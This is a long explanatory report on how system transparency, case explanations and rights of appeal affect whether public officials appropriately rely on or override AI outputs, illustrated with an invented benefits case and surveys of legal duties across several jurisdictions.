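# How transparency and contestability affect reliance on AI outputs in public decisions

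## What reliance, transparency and contestability mean in public decisions

Public authorities use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which report of child neglect needs a visit, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail and whose face matches a photograph. In many cases an official still makes the decision after seeing the system's score, category or generated text. Lawmakers and agencies have tried to make this arrangement safer by requiring openness about the systems and by giving people a way to dispute the results. Research can test whether either measure changes what officials do with an output, but the answer depends on what is meant by reliance, transparency and contestability, which researchers, lawyers and agencies often use loosely. This section introduces these terms through an invented case.

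### A flagged claim

Mrs Hallam, a school cook on hourly pay, claims help with her rent. The national benefits agency runs a system that compares what claimants declare with what employers report to the tax office. It flags her claim as "possible undeclared income", with a score of 82 out of 100. The flag is wrong because her school changed payroll firms in March and both firms reported that month's wages of £1,140, so the tax record now shows two jobs. A caseworker sees the flag and stops her payments. The agency also sends the flag to the city's housing department, which cancels her repayment plan for rent arrears. Mrs Hallam asks the agency to look again, without success, and appeals to a tribunal.

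The score and the label are *AI outputs*, meaning scores, categories, rankings, matches, recommendations or generated text that a system gives to a decision-maker. Mrs Hallam is the *affected person*, the person the agency is deciding about. The housing department is a *partner institution*, a body that acts on an output that another body produced or supplied.

Some of these systems barely qualify as AI. The agency's flag might come from a model trained on past fraud cases, or from one line of code that picks out any claim where recorded earnings exceed declared earnings by a tenth. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five types: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models whose learned logic a person can read, "black-box" models with unreadable logic, general-purpose models, such as those that write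 text, and agentic systems that carry out tasks. The paper also examines how carefully highly cited papers in the field distinguish these types. Of those papers, 31 per cent used a motivating example that was a different type of system from the one they studied, and 41 per cent drew conclusions broader than their system could support.

The warning matters because several of the best-documented public systems use fixed rules or database matches, without machine learning. Fixed rules can also be hard to follow, because thousands of them can interact in ways that no official can keep in mind. Even a rule that anyone can read may give unintended results on real data. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months without work, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

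### Reliance and oversight

*Reliance* means letting an output determine or change a decision. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and one can occur without the other, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. For example, a caseworker may distrust an AI system's flags but follow them anyway because there are forty to clear by Friday. *Appropriate reliance* means following an output when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

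The final decision alone is not enough to tell which of these happened. If the caseworker had read the file first and already meant to stop the payments, the flag changed nothing. In most of the experiments in the review, participants therefore decide alone first, then see the output and may revise their decision. This allows two separate measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the output when they started out wrong and the output was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their own decision when they started out right and the output was wrong. Someone who always defers to the output gets a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second.

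Inappropriate reliance takes several forms. If Mrs Hallam's file contained a letter from the school about the change of payroll firm and the caseworker stopped the payments anyway, that would be *automation bias*, which means following an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. A caseworker who habitually dismisses the flags, although they identify undeclared income more accurately than unaided caseworkers do, shows *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's output although it is more accurate than the alternative. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats automation bias as complying too much and algorithm aversion as its opposite, complying too little.

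*Selective adherence*, which can involve both, means following an output more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or a group stereotype. A caseworker who assumes that cooks and cleaners take cash in hand might act on Mrs Hallam's flag at once but query an identical flag against a retired accountant. If an office's caseworkers did this, their average reliance on the flags could still look balanced.

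The caseworker's power to set the flag aside is a form of *human oversight*, in which a person can review an output and stop or change its effect. An *override* is a decision by an authorised person that departs from the output. A person may have this power formally but be unable to use it in practice. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that monitors data use by the EU's own institutions, adopts four conditions for effective oversight. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the operator must have the information needed to judge the output, be genuinely free to depart from it, and intend to use the role for its purpose. A caseworker who has an override button but cannot see the tax record, and whose manager questions every override, meets the first condition but fails the second and third.

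### Transparency and explanation

*System transparency* is disclosure about a system as a whole, covering its existence, purpose, data, logic and tested accuracy. A *case explanation* gives the reason for the system's output in a particular case. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, draws a similar distinction in *What goes into an explanation?* between "process-based" explanations of how an organisation designed and governs its system and "outcome-based" explanations of a particular decision.

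Information about the whole system and an explanation of an individual score can't replace each other. The benefits agency could publish its code, data sources and an accuracy figure, and the caseworker would still not know why Mrs Hallam scored 82. A note beside the score reading "second employer, March, £1,140, not declared" would help the caseworker find the mistake quickly, but it wouldn't show how often the flags are wrong.

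A popular form of case explanation is the counterfactual explanation, which describes how the output would have differed if some input had been different. For Mrs Hallam it might read: "The system would not have flagged this claim if recorded earnings had been £1,140 lower." This is true but does not reveal the double entry. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, conclude that counterfactuals can help to expose discrimination, because they can show that a forbidden characteristic made the difference, but are an inefficient way to find errors in data. Mrs Hallam needs something closer to what the ICO calls a data explanation, an account of which data went into the decision and where they came from.

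Suppose the caseworker also has a language model's summary of the file, which includes the sentence "The claimant has held a second job since March." She needs to know which document the sentence rests on so that she can open it. Documentation of the model, or an account of why it produced those words, would not help her much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on human review of software that generative models build and test, lists provenance among the things a reviewer must have at the moment of decision, along with the evidence and the machine's uncertainty. Knowing the source does not guarantee that the sentence is true, because the source itself may be wrong, as the tax record is in this case.

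All of this information can be available without being useful to anyone. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is only available, and effective transparency, where its audience can understand and use it. They add that transparency means little to the people subject to a decision unless it is linked to some action those people can take.

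### Three points of challenge

*Contestability* is the practical ability to dispute an output or decision and have it changed. Huang and Grote prefer a narrower sense: providing information that a person can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. They ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which can be weaker than the evidence needed to overturn the decision. A bank statement showing one wage payment in March would be enough to get Mrs Hallam a review, and confirmation from the tax office that the second entry is a duplicate would be enough to overturn the decision.

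The narrow definition simplifies the analysis but is less useful for public decisions, because Huang and Grote assume full automation and set aside cases in which a human has the final say. When a caseworker decides, Mrs Hallam can dispute both the flag and the caseworker's interpretation of it. The broader definition covers both kinds of dispute, as well as cases in which officials themselves dispute an output.

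Contesting a decision also differs from seeking recourse, which means finding out how to get a better decision next time. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone contesting it does not. Mrs Hallam had already declared all her earnings, so advice to do so in future would not help her.

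A challenge could arise at three points in her claim. The first is before the decision, when the housing department or a colleague of the caseworker asks what the flag is based on. Asking then could prevent the harm altogether, but the housing department received a label without the tax record behind it, so it has little reason to ask and nothing to check.

After the decision, it is up to Mrs Hallam to challenge it, first through the agency's internal review and then at the tribunal. To do so, she has to know that the agency has made a decision, roughly why, and whom to write to. An agency that receives few objections may still have made many mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an objection process by the number of cases it receives, since people may stay silent if they do not know the procedure or fear that complaining will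 count against them.

A court or a watchdog can also examine the system as a whole. If the tribunal restores Mrs Hallam's payments, everyone else whose employer changed payroll firms is still flagged. Whether the agency should run this match at all is what Huang and Grote call a question of justification. It requires different evidence: error rates across all claimants, differences between groups, and the legal basis. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), an interview study with 14 experts on AI regulation that used a welfare case, likewise separates individual from collective challenges, and courts from other channels. Murray-Rust and colleagues point out that before people can bring a collective challenge, they have to discover that they belong to a group the system treats badly, which they can't learn from a single decision letter.

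### Reading an override rate

The rate at which officials override AI outputs does not, on its own, show whether they think for themselves, though agencies may cite it as evidence that they do and critics as evidence that they don't. Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 outputs and override 50 of them, or 5 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that every output is plainly right or wrong, so that overriding a wrong one always produces the right decision. In the northern office 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong, and in the southern office 30 per cent are.

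| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 300 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs that officials follow | 0 to 50 | 250 to 300 |
| Mistaken decisions in total | 0 to 100 | 250 to 350 |

The ranges are calculated as follows. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *o* the share that officials override, and *h* the share that are both. Officials follow wrong outputs in a share *w* − *h* of cases and reject right ones in a share *o* − *h*, so the share of mistaken decisions is *w* + *o* − 2*h*. The override rate gives only *o*. If the northern office's 50 overrides fall on exactly the 50 wrong outputs, it makes no mistaken decisions. If they fall at random, 9.5 per cent of its decisions are wrong, nearly twice the share with no overrides.

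The southern office has a problem on any interpretation, because it accepts at least 250 wrong outputs. This does not establish automation bias, which requires that officials had evidence against the output. If only the tax office could have seen the double entries, the caseworkers followed wrong flags because they had no evidence that the flags were wrong. In that case, access to the record might help them, but more training in scepticism would not.

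High override rates are just as ambiguous. An office that overrides 40 per cent of outputs when 5 per cent are wrong is rejecting many correct ones. If 40 per cent are wrong and officials catch them all, the oversight works but the system is poor. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) likewise states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has design deficiencies and should not be used until its makers have dealt with them.

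*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sensibly recommends comparing the override rate with the measured error rate. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing its outputs. That holds over a long run of cases, but a reviewer who has seen twenty outputs from a machine that errs once in a thousand probably had nothing to override. Measuring the errors is harder. A benefits agency may not learn that a flag was wrong unless someone investigates or appeals, which is why both the paper and the EDPS suggest planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

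Judging reliance fully requires knowing whether the output was right, what the official would have decided without it, and what the official did decide. Kinds of evidence differ in how many of these facts they can supply. Theory and law come first, because they set out why openness and the prospect of challenge should affect officials, and what agencies owe the people they decide about. Experiments follow, first on civil servants and police officers and then on explanations. They can supply all three facts, but often use artificial tasks and unrepresentative participants. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Field data from courts and child protection record real decisions, but usually provide no sure way to tell which were right. Interviews and agencies' own override records come next, and then records of appeals, which leave out everyone who did not appeal.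 Court rulings and official inquiries reconstruct single systems in detail, but tend to concern systems that had already gone badly wrong. Case reports come last and cover outputs that pass from one institution to another, as Mrs Hallam's flag did.

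## Theory: why opacity and the prospect of challenge should change reliance

Opacity and the prospect of challenge affect different parts of an official's decision. An output is opaque when the official cannot see what it is based on, which makes a wrong output hard to tell from a right one. The prospect of challenge changes the consequences a mistake may later have for the official, but it does not make wrong outputs easier to spot. This section uses two small models with invented numbers to separate these effects. Research on accountability suggests where real officials will depart from the models.

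### What an explanation has to achieve

Suppose the benefits agency's system handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. If caseworkers follow every output, the agency makes 100 mistakes. The agency then adds a case explanation to each output, which leads caseworkers to catch 40 of the wrong outputs but also to overturn 30 right ones. Mistakes fall to 100 − 40 + 30 = 90. If caseworkers overturn 50 right outputs instead of 30, mistakes rise to 110.

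So an explanation reduces mistakes only when it leads to more good reversals than bad ones. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one here, so caseworkers who catch 40 per cent of the wrong outputs add more mistakes than they prevent once they overturn more than 4.4 per cent of the right ones. That threshold falls as systems improve. A better system might get only 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. If caseworkers again catch 40 per cent of the wrong outputs and overturn 3.3 per cent of the right ones, as they did when mistakes fell to 90, they prevent 8 mistakes and add about 33, which raises the total from 20 to about 45.

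This count treats all mistakes alike, but an agency may not want to. Suppose the 40 catches are wrongful refusals of families that were prevented, and the 50 bad reversals are payments to people who did not qualify. Mistakes rise by 10, but the agency still gains if it considers a wrongful refusal more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

Good reversals will outnumber bad ones only if the explanation helps the caseworker tell wrong outputs from right ones. The note "second employer, March, £1,140, not declared" can do this, because the caseworker can compare it with the school's letter about its change of payroll firm. A fluent paragraph about risk patterns would read equally well whether the flag was right or wrong, and might raise the caseworker's confidence in both cases. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that explanations can increase over-reliance,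 but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

In principle, a confidence figure alone could help too, by showing which outputs are doubtful. But in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice, confidence information did not make participants more accurate in using the advice. This may be because a confidence figure gives people a reason to doubt an output but nothing to check.

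### What a mistake costs the official

A caseworker who suspects that an AI output is wrong must decide whether to override it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *B* the harm to the caseworker from overriding a correct output, and *F* the harm to the caseworker from following a wrong one. These harms can include reprimands, extra work and loss of standing with others. In an experiment with administrative leaders in Denmark, Schillemans and Aleksovska found that relational motives help to explain decisions even when the people demanding an account cannot punish anyone.

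On average, overriding costs (1 − *p*)*B* and following costs *pF*. Overriding therefore pays when *pF* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *F*).

With *B* = 3 and *F* = 1, the threshold is 0.75, so a caseworker who thinks a flag is 70 per cent likely to be wrong will still follow it. *B* might be three times *F* in an office where managers question every override and nobody asks about the flags that caseworkers follow. An observer would record automation bias, although the caseworker has read the evidence correctly and is following the flag to avoid blame, much as a judge might follow a recommendation for the same reason.

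Appeals can raise *F*, which is the harm an exposed mistake does to the caseworker multiplied by the likelihood of exposure. Suppose that harm is 6. If one in six wrongly followed flags is exposed, *F* is 1. If appeals expose half of them, *F* is 3 and the threshold falls to 0.5. When both kinds of mistake do equal harm to the public, overriding also starts to serve the public at 0.5, so a higher *F* would lead to too many overrides. At *F* = 9, the threshold is 0.25, and caseworkers would override some outputs that are nearly three times as likely to be right as wrong.

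This pressure does little to help an official who can't inspect the outputs. If 100 in 1,000 are wrong and the official can't tell which, *p* is 0.1 for every output, well below either threshold. Overriding would be worthwhile only if *F* exceeded 27, and then it would be worthwhile to override every output.

Where a check is possible, appeals also affect whether it is worth the effort. The expected loss from following an unexamined output is *pF*, which is 0.1 without appeals (*F* = 1) and 0.3 with them (*F* = 3). Even a perfect check can save no more than that. If opening the tax record takes the caseworker time equivalent to a loss of 0.2, it is worth doing with appeals but not without them. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary, warns that a person may remain formally responsible while relying too heavily on a machine's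 output, which leaves the oversight too weak to protect anyone.

Incentives may also explain some of the disagreement among experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four of the others used experts on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to review the recommendations. But experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motivation from that of expertise.

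### When only refused people can appeal

In the model so far, appeals add to the cost of following wrong outputs. In benefit decisions, usually only people who are refused have a reason to appeal, so appeals raise the cost of wrongful refusals. An official can wrongly refuse someone by following an incorrect recommendation to refuse or by overriding a correct recommendation to grant. Suppose appeals add 2 to the cost of a wrongful refusal and nothing to the cost of a wrongful grant.

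| Situation | *B* | *F* | Override when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Appeals, and the output recommends refusal | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Appeals, and the output recommends a grant | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |

Caseworkers become more willing to override a recommended refusal and less willing to override a recommended grant, so they grant more often, whether or not their decisions become more accurate. That may be welcome if auditors and journalists already punish officials more for wrongful payments than for wrongful refusals. The shift is more worrying when a wrong grant endangers someone else. In child protection, for example, a parent can dispute a decision to open a case, but a young child can hardly appeal against a decision to close one.

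The effect may also differ between claimants. If caseworkers expect a retired accountant to appeal and a school cook to give up, *F* rises for the accountant's file and stays at 1 for the cook's. Caseworkers would then give identical flags different amounts of scrutiny, even though both claimants have the same legal right.

### Accountability before and after the decision

The model assumes that officials weigh the evidence in front of them. Experiments on automation show that people often do not. *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes a flight simulation with 80 students, half of whom had an automated monitoring aid. The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, and the researchers told students that it could fail but that their gauges never did. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 for the others. But they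 missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.2. On six further occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.9 times on average, even though they rated the aid as less reliable than it was.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick later tested whether it would help if people expected to have to justify their conduct to someone, which psychologists call accountability. According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, accountable participants missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent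 of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared when the students were accountable.

Professionals may respond less to such pressure. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots who flew test scenarios in highly automated cockpits and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Accountability had a more encouraging effect on professional regulators in an experiment by Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University. It improved their recall of the information and removed their tendency to overweight whatever they had read last, though the experiment involved no automated aid.

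These differences fit a broader finding that only some forms of accountability help. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found the clearest benefits when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to answer to an audience they did not know. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The useful kind requires that people respect the audience, cannot guess its views, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

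The prospect of challenge should change reliance because people adjust their thinking to satisfy an audience. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability*, a 1989 experiment, tested a model in which people respond to accountability in three ways. People who know what the audience thinks shift towards its view, because that takes the least effort. If they don't know, they try to anticipate objections and so think more carefully. People who have already committed themselves to a position look for arguments to support it.

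The model predicts that a caseworker at the benefits agency who answers to a manager known to favour the new system will follow more flags, both right and wrong. A caseworker who answers to a tribunal whose views are harder to guess should read the file more closely, provided they have the tribunal in mind before stopping the payments. If the agency sends Mrs Hallam's complaint back to the same caseworker, that person is more likely to build a better defence of the original decision than to reconsider it. *Computer Says No* (2021) suggests another remedy, putting the users of decision aids in direct contact with the people affected.

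Even careful thought may not produce appropriate reliance. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla propose that accountable people examine an adviser's imperfections more critically and may penalise an algorithm more than a human for the same error rate. If so, accountability could replace automation bias with algorithm aversion.

### Who takes the blame

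An automated aid can also weaken the official's sense of responsibility. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* calls this a "moral buffer", in which users who regard a computer as a legitimate authority can feel distant from what they do with its advice. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, compares this to the way people feel less responsible when they share a task with colleagues. Reminders may not be enough to restore the sense of responsibility. In the study's experiment, telling participants about possible system errors made them check more, but telling them about their responsibility did not.

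Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues that when something goes wrong, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame while the technology keeps its reputation.

In the model, a moral buffer lowers *F* and a crumple zone raises it. Both can affect the same caseworker at different times, since someone who felt covered by the system when stopping the payments may still be blamed when the tribunal restores them. Blame can't improve a decision if the official didn't expect it when deciding, and even expected blame may not help if the official can't see the tax record. Officials may instead ask for a transfer, or write longer justifications for following the system's recommendation.

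In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 policies and makes a wider criticism on similar grounds. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. A legislature that would hesitate to let a doubtful algorithm decide on benefits may accept it if a caseworker has the last word. If the caseworker cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the agency and the vendor can still use the system and blame the caseworker for them. Green also objects that a right to human review leaves the people harmed by a decision to seek a remedy themselves.

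This objection can hold even when oversight helps. Suppose, in the earlier example, that caseworkers without any system would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The agency adopts a system that makes 100, on the promise of human oversight, and oversight reduces the mistakes to 90. Claimants are still worse off than before, with 10 more mistakes per 1,000 claims. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit that case for democratic approval.

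Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence more mixed than Green does. They cite studies in which operators found a system's errors, and others in which people and machines did better together. In one such arrangement, which improved accuracy on certain tasks, the machine proposes a set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person chooses only when the set has more than one member. They also set out the four conditions for effective oversight that reappear in the EDPS's guidance, and add that people are morally responsible for the outcome if they can intervene, know enough and control their own actions. By that standard, a caseworker who could not have known that the flag was wrong should not be blamed for it, which supports Elish's complaint.

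Other replies keep human oversight but shift the burden away from the individual. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats oversight as a job that organisations can design so that people are able to master it and find it meaningful. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures lie outside the human's control and that the law should assign responsibility accordingly. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that current rules rest on doubtful assumptions about human judgment but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard.

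Much of this is compatible with Green's proposal, since an agency could use the four conditions to make the case Green wants. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether the oversight works. Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has evidence that it does. That seems the better default for a new system that stops people's rent money, because the agency can run a trial more easily than claimants can recover from an eviction. It is less clearly better where unaided officials are already making serious mistakes, since those mistakes continue to harm people while the agency waits.

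### How success can make delegation hard to reverse

Both models hold officials' skill constant, but years of working with a system may change it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyse this problem with principal-agent theory, which deals with delegating work to a party that cannot be fully monitored. They describe a "failure by success" that begins when a system works and saves time. The agency then gives it more cases and employs fewer people who can do the work by hand. Expertise declines, sunk costs grow, and the agency comes to depend on its vendor. If the system later performs worse or the public changes its mind about it, the agency may have no one left who can take the work back.

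The loss would also weaken oversight long before an agency tried to switch off an AI system. If the experienced caseworkers who caught 40 wrong outputs and overturned 30 right ones retire, successors who have never assessed a claim unaided might catch only 20 and still overturn 30. Mistakes would rise from 90 to 110, and a manager seeing these figures could reasonably tell staff to stop overriding, since following every output would produce only 100 mistakes. Caseworkers would then get even less practice. An appeal tribunal could still order a fresh decision, but the agency would have few people able to make one.

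This outcome is not inevitable. Automating routine claims can leave staff more time for difficult ones, and an agency could have them decide a sample of cases unaided to keep in practice. Wuttke and colleagues asked 1,198 people in the UK to react to descriptions of AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. A description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.2 to 3.7. When the description also mentioned dependence on AI and the erosion of human capacity, trust fell below its level for human-run services, and the sense of losing control rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. These results measure citizens' attitudes to a risk described to them, not whether officials lose expertise. To test for that loss, researchers would have to follow officials' skills over several years.

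### Five predictions

Theory can show what could happen, but not how often it does. It is useful here for predicting what the data should look like if the arguments are right.

1. Explanations that point to a record the official can check should increase overrides of wrong outputs more than overrides of right ones. Explanations that offer only plausible reasons should affect both about equally.
2. The prospect of appeal should improve accuracy mainly where officials can inspect the evidence behind an output. Elsewhere it should change little, or lead officials to override right and wrong outputs alike.
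3. Where only refused people can appeal, officials should depart more often from recommended refusals and less often from recommended grants. Overall accuracy may stay the same or fall.
4. The longer an office has used a system, the worse its staff should do on cases they must decide without it, unless they regularly practise unaided. Newer staff who have never worked without the system should do worst.
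5. A partner institution that cannot inspect an output should follow it at about the same rate whether it is right or wrong. Appeals against the partner's own decisions should not change this unless the partner can obtain the underlying record or send the case back. The housing department, for instance, should cancel as many repayment plans on mistaken flags as on sound ones, in proportion to the number of each that it receives.

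## Legal duties to explain and review, and what governments disclose

In the models above, the prospect of a challenge improves decisions only if officials can check an output. The affected person must also know there is something to dispute. Law can help with both by requiring agencies to tell people that a system is involved, explain decisions, have a person review them and allow appeals. Whether these duties apply often depends on how much of the decision a human made, and therefore on how far officials rely on the output.

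### What five jurisdictions require

The table lists the main general duties of public bodies as of 5 December 2026. Additional rules cover particular benefits, the police and individual states or provinces.

| | Notice | Case explanation | Human review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | For solely automated decisions; for high-risk AI that assists decisions, from 2 December 2027 | For solely automated decisions; a wider right under the AI Act has an uncertain start | For solely automated decisions; oversight of high-risk AI from 2 December 2027 | Right to contest solely automated decisions; otherwise national law |
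| UK | For significant, solely automated decisions, in this form since 5 February 2026 | Information about the decision, for the same decisions; other laws sometimes require reasons | For the same decisions | Right to contest the same decisions; otherwise statutory appeals and judicial review |
| Canada (federal) | Before the decision, even if the system only assists | After the decision, with more detail for higher-impact systems | A person makes the final decision at the higher impact levels | Agencies must tell people which existing routes they can use |
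| United States (federal) | Public inventories of AI uses | Brief grounds for most written denials, with or without AI | Oversight of "high-impact" AI where practicable, due by April 2026 | Human review and appeal where appropriate; hearings for some benefits |
| Australia (federal) | General description in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 | Written reasons on request for many decisions | Mostly through review after the decision | A tribunal can decide many cases afresh |

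The European and British data-protection rights apply mainly where no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy that binds federal departments, also covers systems that only help an official decide. Someone in Mrs Hallam's position in Canada should therefore receive notice and an explanation, even though a caseworker stopped her payments.

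In the United States and Australia, general administrative law entitles many people to reasons for an agency's decision, whether or not the agency used AI. Those reasons can omit the AI output. If Mrs Hallam's letter gave "undeclared income" as the reason, she would not learn that a mismatch between two databases had prompted the decision, so she would not know to ask for the tax record.

The duties also differ in legal force. The American oversight rules come from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Like the Canadian directive, the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, not a statute, so it is harder for an affected person to enforce. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it lets an agency's chief AI officer waive individual requirements.

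In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments. This older protection is stronger for the people it covers because most of the other appeals in the table come after the decision, when a family may already have missed a rent payment.

Australia's new notice duty, created by a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, begins five days after the date of the table. Agencies will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make, and the kinds of personal information those programs use. This is a limited form of system transparency, because a claimant could learn from the policy that the agency automates some benefit decisions but not whether it automated hers.

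### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further than data-protection law because it also covers systems that leave the decision to a human. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to reliance on AI outputs.

| Article | Duty | Date for Annex III systems |
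|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design systems so that people can oversee them, understand the risk of automation bias and override outputs | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Organisations using a system must give its overseers competence, training and authority, and notify people when it helps to decide about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
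| 86 | Organisations using a system must explain, on request, its role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026, with the doubts described below |

All four were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, postponed the first three. Its preamble cites the late arrival of technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Some countries had still not appointed supervisors when the amendment passed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

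Public bodies may not have to meet the high-risk duties until well after the new date of 2 December 2027. A system already on the market before then is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that installed a flagging system in 2025 and never redesigned it could therefore run it for five years before Article 26 required trained overseers.

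*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the article covers decisions based on an AI output even when a human is involved. It would therefore cover Mrs Hallam's case if she lived in the EU and the flag came from a high-risk system. Its start date is less clear than those of the other three. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, because it is in a different chapter, so it formally applies already. But it gives rights only when the system is high-risk, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

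For high-risk systems already in use, the agency seems to have the stronger argument that Article 86 does not yet apply, although a claimant could argue that being listed in Annex III is enough. The transitional clause suspends the whole regulation for operators of these older systems, except for its outright prohibitions, and not just the postponed chapter, so a person refused a benefit in December 2026 may be unable to rely on Article 86.

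The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. From February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. Staff who do not understand a system are poorly placed to judge its outputs, even when they have clear formal power to override them.

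### When a score counts as a decision

For now, the main EU-wide protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies will usually need an authorising law, which must contain safeguards.

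The word "solely" seems to exclude most of these systems, because an official signs the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that exclusion in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness, sent it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had assessed her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

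The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On those facts, the score played a determining role even though the bank made the final decision on the loan.

The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. The bank could not give her one either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has the information.

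Whether an automated flag is lawful can therefore depend on how another institution uses it. If Mrs Hallam lived in an EU country, the city's housing department would be in the bank's position, with a label it cannot explain. If the department cancels a repayment plan almost every time it receives a flag, the flag may count as the benefits agency's decision. The agency would then need a law that authorises the automated flag, and it would owe her an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest it. If housing officers open each file and often keep the plan in place, the flag is probably only preparation for their own decision.

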